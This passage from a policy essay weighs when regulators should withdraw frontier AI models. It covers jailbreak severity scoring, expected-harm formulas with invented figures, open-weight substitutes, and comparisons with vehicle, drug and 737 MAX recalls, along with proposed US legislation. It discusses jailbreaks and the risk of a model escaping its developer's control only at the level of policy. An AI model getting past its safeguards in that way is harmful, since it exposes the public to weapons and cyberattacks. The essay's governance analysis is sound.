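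Assessors will need to use that discretion, because adding scores can rank a less severe jailbreak above a more severe one. Suppose each question is worth up to 4 points. A secret jailbreak that gives experts a devastating new weapon might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 6. A well-known jailbreak that saves beginners a little time on many small attacks might score 1, 3, 4 and 4, for a total of 12.

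The question about breadth would be more of a problem in biology. A jailbreak that works on one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which is reasonable because there are millions of vulnerabilities and defenders can repair each one. A jailbreak that unlocked the plans for one pathogen would be just as narrow, even though an attacker needs only one pathogen.

Capability gain also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner finds it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A grade can therefore fall to zero even if nobody has fixed the model. That is the right result for deciding whether withdrawal would help, but it is a poor measure of how much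 danger the public is in.

The firms drafting the scale all sell AI models or the computing power that runs them, and a lenient scale would protect their income. The easiest way to make it lenient would be to overestimate what other tools can already do. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June relied on its own comparison with other tools. The rule against lowering grades helps a little, and rivals have some reason to check each other's scores.

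Firms could reasonably write the first draft, because they know most about jailbreaks, but someone else should do the scoring when a withdrawal might depend on it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for software flaws, is a precedent for this, and Anthropic cites it as a model. Software companies score their own flaws on it, but a US government database has also long published independent scores.

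### Comparing the harm with the loss

A regulator that accepted the first three premises would still have to ask whether withdrawal would do more good than harm. One way is to estimate the harm that the model adds each month:

monthly expected harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success × loss per success

The added chance of success is an attacker's chance of success with this model minus their chance with the best substitute. As an example with invented numbers, suppose attackers make 200 attempts a month, 1 per cent get past the safeguards, the model raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points for each of those attackers, and a successful attack does $1 billion of damage.

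200 × 0.01 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $100 million a month

If withdrawing the model would cost its users $60 million a month in lost benefits, the company should still withdraw it. But if a good substitute is available, so that the model adds only 1 percentage point to an attacker's chances, the expected harm falls to $20 million and the company should keep the model on sale. The same is true whenever the added chance is below 3 points.

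However, that reversal assumes that the substitute doesn't help honest customers. If it is good enough for most attackers, it may also be good enough for most hospitals. Suppose it reduces the users' loss by the same four-fifths, from $60 million to $12 million. The harm then exceeds the loss again, so the company should withdraw the model. A substitute is a reason to keep a model only if it serves attackers better than it serves everyone else. An open-weight substitute may well do so, since an attacker can strip out its safeguards, while a hospital may want a supplier that provides support and accepts responsibility for mistakes.

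The regulator should also compare withdrawal with milder measures. Suppose the company could cut the attempts from 200 to 20 by serving only vetted hospitals and laboratories. This would avoid $90 million of harm and cost everyone else $15 million a month. Withdrawing the model from the vetted users too would avoid only another $10 million of harm and cost another $45 million. Restricting access is therefore better than withdrawal, though withdrawal is still better than doing nothing.

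The obvious objection to the fifth premise is that nobody knows these numbers. If each of the first three could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the monthly harm could be anywhere from about $4 million to $2.7 billion, so no regulator could tell whether it is above or below $60 million.

The calculation is still useful because it shows which number to investigate. The regulator can use trials on novices to measure the added chance of success, and expert testing to measure the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. It can hardly measure how many people are trying. If the answer depends mainly on that number, more testing won't settle the case, and the regulator will have to decide whether the uncertainty should count for or against withdrawal.

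### What attackers could use instead

The fourth premise fails if attackers can switch to another model, and the best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka compared general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

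These figures suggest that withdrawing a leading model reduces harm for a few months. In the invented example, withdrawal is worth $40 million a month ($100 million of harm avoided, less $60 million of benefit lost). If a substitute that is useful only to attackers arrives after six months, the total gain is $240 million. From then on, the withdrawal costs $40 million a month, so the gain is gone after another six months. A withdrawal order should therefore be reviewed whenever a comparable model becomes available.

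The case for withdrawal is even weaker for the biology company, because the outside biologists found the skill five months after release. Assuming the model was among the best in the world at launch, open-weight models will catch up with it in a month or two if they lag the best models by six or seven months, and have already caught up if they lag by three.

But neither estimate is about biology. A model can match another on general benchmarks and still be much worse at guiding laboratory work, particularly if its developer filtered its training data. A regulator would have to test how well the available substitutes can guide that work. Any withdrawal would also have to come quickly, because it does the most good just after release, even though the evidence of danger is likely to be weakest then.

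Substitutes also create a loophole. Suppose two companies sell hosted models with the same dangerous capability. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other one. If the regulator judges each model separately, both stay on sale, although withdrawing both would remove most of the danger. The regulator has to assess equally capable models together and give both companies the same withdrawal deadline.

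That is hard to do when one of the models is foreign and anyone can download it. An article on Rep. Lieu's website describes officials and AI leaders debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. A government could stop American companies from offering such a model as a service, but this would inconvenience businesses more than criminals because the government couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

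A few months can still be valuable if people use them to prepare. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, is the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the formula, resilience lowers both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. If better disease surveillance and protective equipment halved the loss from each successful attack, the monthly harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million, and the biology company could keep its model on sale.

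Unlike withdrawal, resilience protects against every model at once, including stolen and downloaded ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends much the same measures for biology, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new outbreaks early. But the most important of these take years to build, according to the full version of the proposal. They are the better long-term answer, but they won't be ready in time to help the regulator who already has the biologists' report.

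### A fixed limit on catastrophe

A small chance of an enormous disaster can have the same expected harm as a larger chance of a modest one. Suppose only one attacker a month tries to start a pandemic. The safeguards stop 99 per cent of these attempts, and the model raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point for those that get through. Suppose also that a pandemic would cost $5 trillion.

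1 × 0.01 × 0.001 × $5 trillion = $50 million a month

This is less than the $60 million that users would lose, so the company should keep selling the model. But the model adds about a 1.2 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic every year. If ten companies sold models like it, together they would add a chance of more than 1 per cent per decade.

Under a fixed limit, the government instead decides that no model may add more than, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and any model over the limit must be withdrawn, however useful it is. Aviation already has such a rule, and an airline can't get an exemption by showing that its passengers benefit greatly from flying. Designers of large aircraft have to show that any failure likely to destroy the plane is "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean about one in a billion for each hour of flight.

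There are good reasons to treat catastrophes this way. The company's customers get the benefits, but everyone bears the risk, including people who have never heard of the model. Nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic. And multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous, uncertain loss can give almost any result, which leaves a company a lot of room to argue.

However, nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 chance that a stranger will start a pandemic. Aircraft engineers can estimate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure because they know from tests how often the parts fail. A fixed limit also ignores the lives a model could save. If the biology model helped drug companies produce a vaccine a year earlier, withdrawing it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

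The regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed limit for the few harms that could kill very large numbers of people and judging all others, including most hacking, by expected harm. Because nobody can measure the probability of these harms directly, the limit would have to be something testers can check, such as a requirement that no outside team be able to get a working plan for a listed pathogen from the model within a set budget. A company could ask for an exemption for vetted users if it could show that withdrawal would itself cause many deaths.

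### Cars, drugs and aircraft

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation of frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted the release of models that fail high safety standards to be "blocked or reversed". These three industries differ in how they reverse releases and in what they require before a product can return.

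| | US vehicle recall | US drug withdrawal | Boeing 737 MAX grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually starts it | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The regulator |
| What the regulator can do | Order a recall after an investigation and a hearing | Withdraw approval after offering a hearing, or suspend it at once if there is an imminent hazard | Ground every aircraft immediately |
| What has to happen before the product returns | The manufacturer repairs each car | The regulator decides that the benefits outweigh the risks, often with limits on who can take the drug | The regulator approves a new design, new training and checks on each aircraft |

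An American carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It then has to notify owners and repair the cars, replace them or refund the price. The agency doesn't normally approve the repair in advance, though it can require a better one if the first doesn't work. Dealers can't hand over a new car covered by the recall until they have fixed it. This system relies on the manufacturer knowing how to repair the fault, and the biology company doesn't know how.

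A drug is a closer comparison because nobody can repair it either. The same molecule helps some patients and harms others. In February 2005, the makers of Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, suspended it after patients in trials developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The US Food and Drug Administration let the drug return unchanged in June 2006, but required its makers to register every patient, prescriber and pharmacy, and to monitor patients for the infection. Many patients had no other treatment that worked as well and were willing to take the risk.

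The biology company could ask for the same arrangement, with vetted hospitals in place of registered patients. But a hospital's consent counts for much less than that of Tysabri's patients, because the patients accepted a risk to themselves, while a hospital using the biology model exposes people it will never meet.

Aviation regulators require the most before a product can return to use. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after many other countries had done so, and lifted the order 20 months later. Boeing had to move some wiring and rewrite the flight-control software that had pushed down the noses of the two planes that crashed. The new software compared two sensors instead of relying on one and could no longer overpower the pilots. Airlines had to retrain pilots in simulators, test the sensors on each plane, and fly each plane without passengers before returning it to service.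 Other countries carried out their own reviews, and China kept its grounding in place for another year.

Boeing's employees had done much of the original safety certification on the FAA's behalf. After the crashes, the FAA took back some of that work and inspected each new 737 MAX itself. Similarly, if a developer judges a model safe and turns out to be wrong, someone other than the developer should make the next safety judgment.

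Boeing could explain why the planes had crashed and show that the new software prevented the same failure. But a developer that edits a model usually can't explain why the edit should hold, so the regulator has to rely more on attacks by outside testers. A 20-month suspension would also be effectively permanent for an AI model, since the model would be obsolete by then.

### Who decides, and how quickly

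In practice, the argument's weakest premise is the sixth, that a competent body can establish all this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that even if the order against Fable 5 was justified, the government had to improvise it from powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Bullock adds that officials can't acquire the necessary expertise in days or months, so Congress should start building it before the next emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposed framework for governing AI, which it describes as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites.

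Anthropic has made two proposals. The first, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, offers lawmakers several options. The second is a draft bill that leaked in October. The table compares both with the Kill Switch Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
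| Who decides | The Department of Homeland Security | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When it takes effect | As soon as practicable | After review, or provisionally in an emergency | When the judge agrees |

The October draft would make withdrawal difficult. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A pathogen would easily meet the threshold for deaths, but the risk would also have to be "imminent", and the biology company could argue that a skill isn't an imminent risk until somebody is known to be planning to use it.

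Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics found Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The critics complained that the draft set no standards for evaluators and made a dangerous model much harder to block. Anthropic admitted that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

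A court is still a good safeguard. A judge who had seen the evidence in June might well have refused to take Fable 5 off the market over a few minor software flaws. But a hearing takes time, and a biological threat may not leave time for one. The June framework suggests a compromise for emergencies, in which the order takes effect immediately and lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. If that period were two weeks, a mistaken order would do limited damage, and the government would have to produce its evidence quickly. This seems better than either bill.

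The framework's treatment of evidence is less convincing. One option would bar the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could act only if the developer had broken the rules on evaluation, or if the developer or its independent evaluator had found a significant risk. This would stop officials from inventing a danger for political reasons, but if the outside biologists sent the agency overwhelming evidence, it would have to wait for the evaluator to agree.

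That gives the evaluator a lot of power, and the developer might be paying the evaluator. Bullock expects evaluators in that position to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. The framework proposes that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in important cases, which would help. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have licensed evaluators and given CAISI, the government's testing body, $100 million a year. But Bullock pointed out that a developer might be able to satisfy that draft by hiring an evaluator and then ignoring its advice. Rep. Obernolte's office credits researchers and civil society groups with helping to improve the draft before the sponsors introduced it.

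### Objections to giving anyone the power

David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended the order against Fable 5, opposes a permanent regulator. In August, he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences. Fortune (2026) quotes him as predicting long queues for approval and an advantage for China, which wouldn't adopt the same rules. The objection about queues is a good one against requiring approval before every release, but it has little force against a power to withdraw the occasional model afterwards, which creates no queue. The objection about China is the problem of substitutes again, and a regulator has to answer it case by case.

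*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. None specifically covers withdrawing a model already on sale, and the blocking power Amodei describes applies to risky training. Anthropic's June framework is clearer about released models, which it would let the government restrict "in extreme cases".

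Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a generally chilly reception outside Anthropic. The usual worry about capture is that large companies will support expensive rules to keep out small ones. The June framework largely avoids this by exempting developers with less than $500 million a year in AI revenue, unless they spend more than $1 billion a year on research. The October draft raises a different worry, that a company has set a very high bar for withdrawing its own products. Sacks's charge fits that draft better than the November plan.

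In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Also in February, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the episode is a fair argument for compulsory powers, because a company can rewrite a voluntary promise just when keeping it would hurt its business, and it may feel forced to if its rivals never made one.

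### Notice to users, and the way back

A hospital that loses the biology model without warning may harm patients. In their 2023 plan for responding to AI incidents, O'Brien, Ee and Williams advised developers to agree with customers in advance that a model might be restricted or withdrawn. They also wanted developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out a common procedure. The Kill Switch Act uses their term "deployment corrections" and includes some of the same measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. It would require the government to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when setting the rules for shutdowns. It would also require a company under an order to notify users where practicable.

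Giving hospitals a month's notice also warns attackers that they have a month left to use the model. The company could cut off the public at once and give vetted hospitals a few weeks to move to another model. Hospitals should also be able to tell the regulator what they would lose, which current EU procedure hardly allows. They could do this after an emergency order is issued and before the regulator decides whether to extend it.

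The company also needs a quick appeal. Under the Kill Switch Act, it would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply. No reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. This is fast, but the bill sets no test for lifting an order once the danger has passed, so a company that had fixed its model would depend on the department's discretion.

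A good withdrawal order would state what the company must do before it can release the model again. If the company claims to have removed the capability, outside testers should attack the new version up to a stated budget, as described earlier. If the company relies on better safeguards, the testers should try new jailbreaks as well as the one that led to the order. The regulator should have a deadline for the retest, perhaps 30 days, because a slow regulator could otherwise turn any suspension into a ban. If a substitute has made the withdrawal pointless, the company should be able to release the model again without a fix.

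### Developers who would rather not know

The biology company's trouble began when somebody tested its model thoroughly. If finding a dangerous skill usually means losing the product, other companies will learn to test less thoroughly or to stop at the first reassuring score. Large fines would make this worse.

A case from the car industry shows how much harm a late recall can do. General Motors began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, about a decade after people at the company learned that the switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths. The recall law already required prompt reporting, but the regulator could then fine a company at most $35 million for a late report, which was very little for a company of that size.

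Heavier fines for concealing problems would help, provided that companies that report them honestly face small fines or none. The Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, but it would require the department to consider whether the company had acted in good faith and whether it had reported the violation itself. Aviation gives stronger protection to people who report themselves. Pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the FAA generally won't punish an unintentional violation.

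Withdrawing a model can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars even with no fine, so a promise of leniency won't persuade it to look for dangerous skills that might force a withdrawal. It is more reliable to take that choice away by having outside evaluators test every leading model for the same list of dangerous skills, on a fixed schedule and with fine-tuning access. A company then gains nothing by keeping its own tests weak. It also has a reason to test harder than the evaluators do, because it would much rather find a dangerous skill before release, while filtering the next model's training data is still cheap and no hospital depends on the current model.
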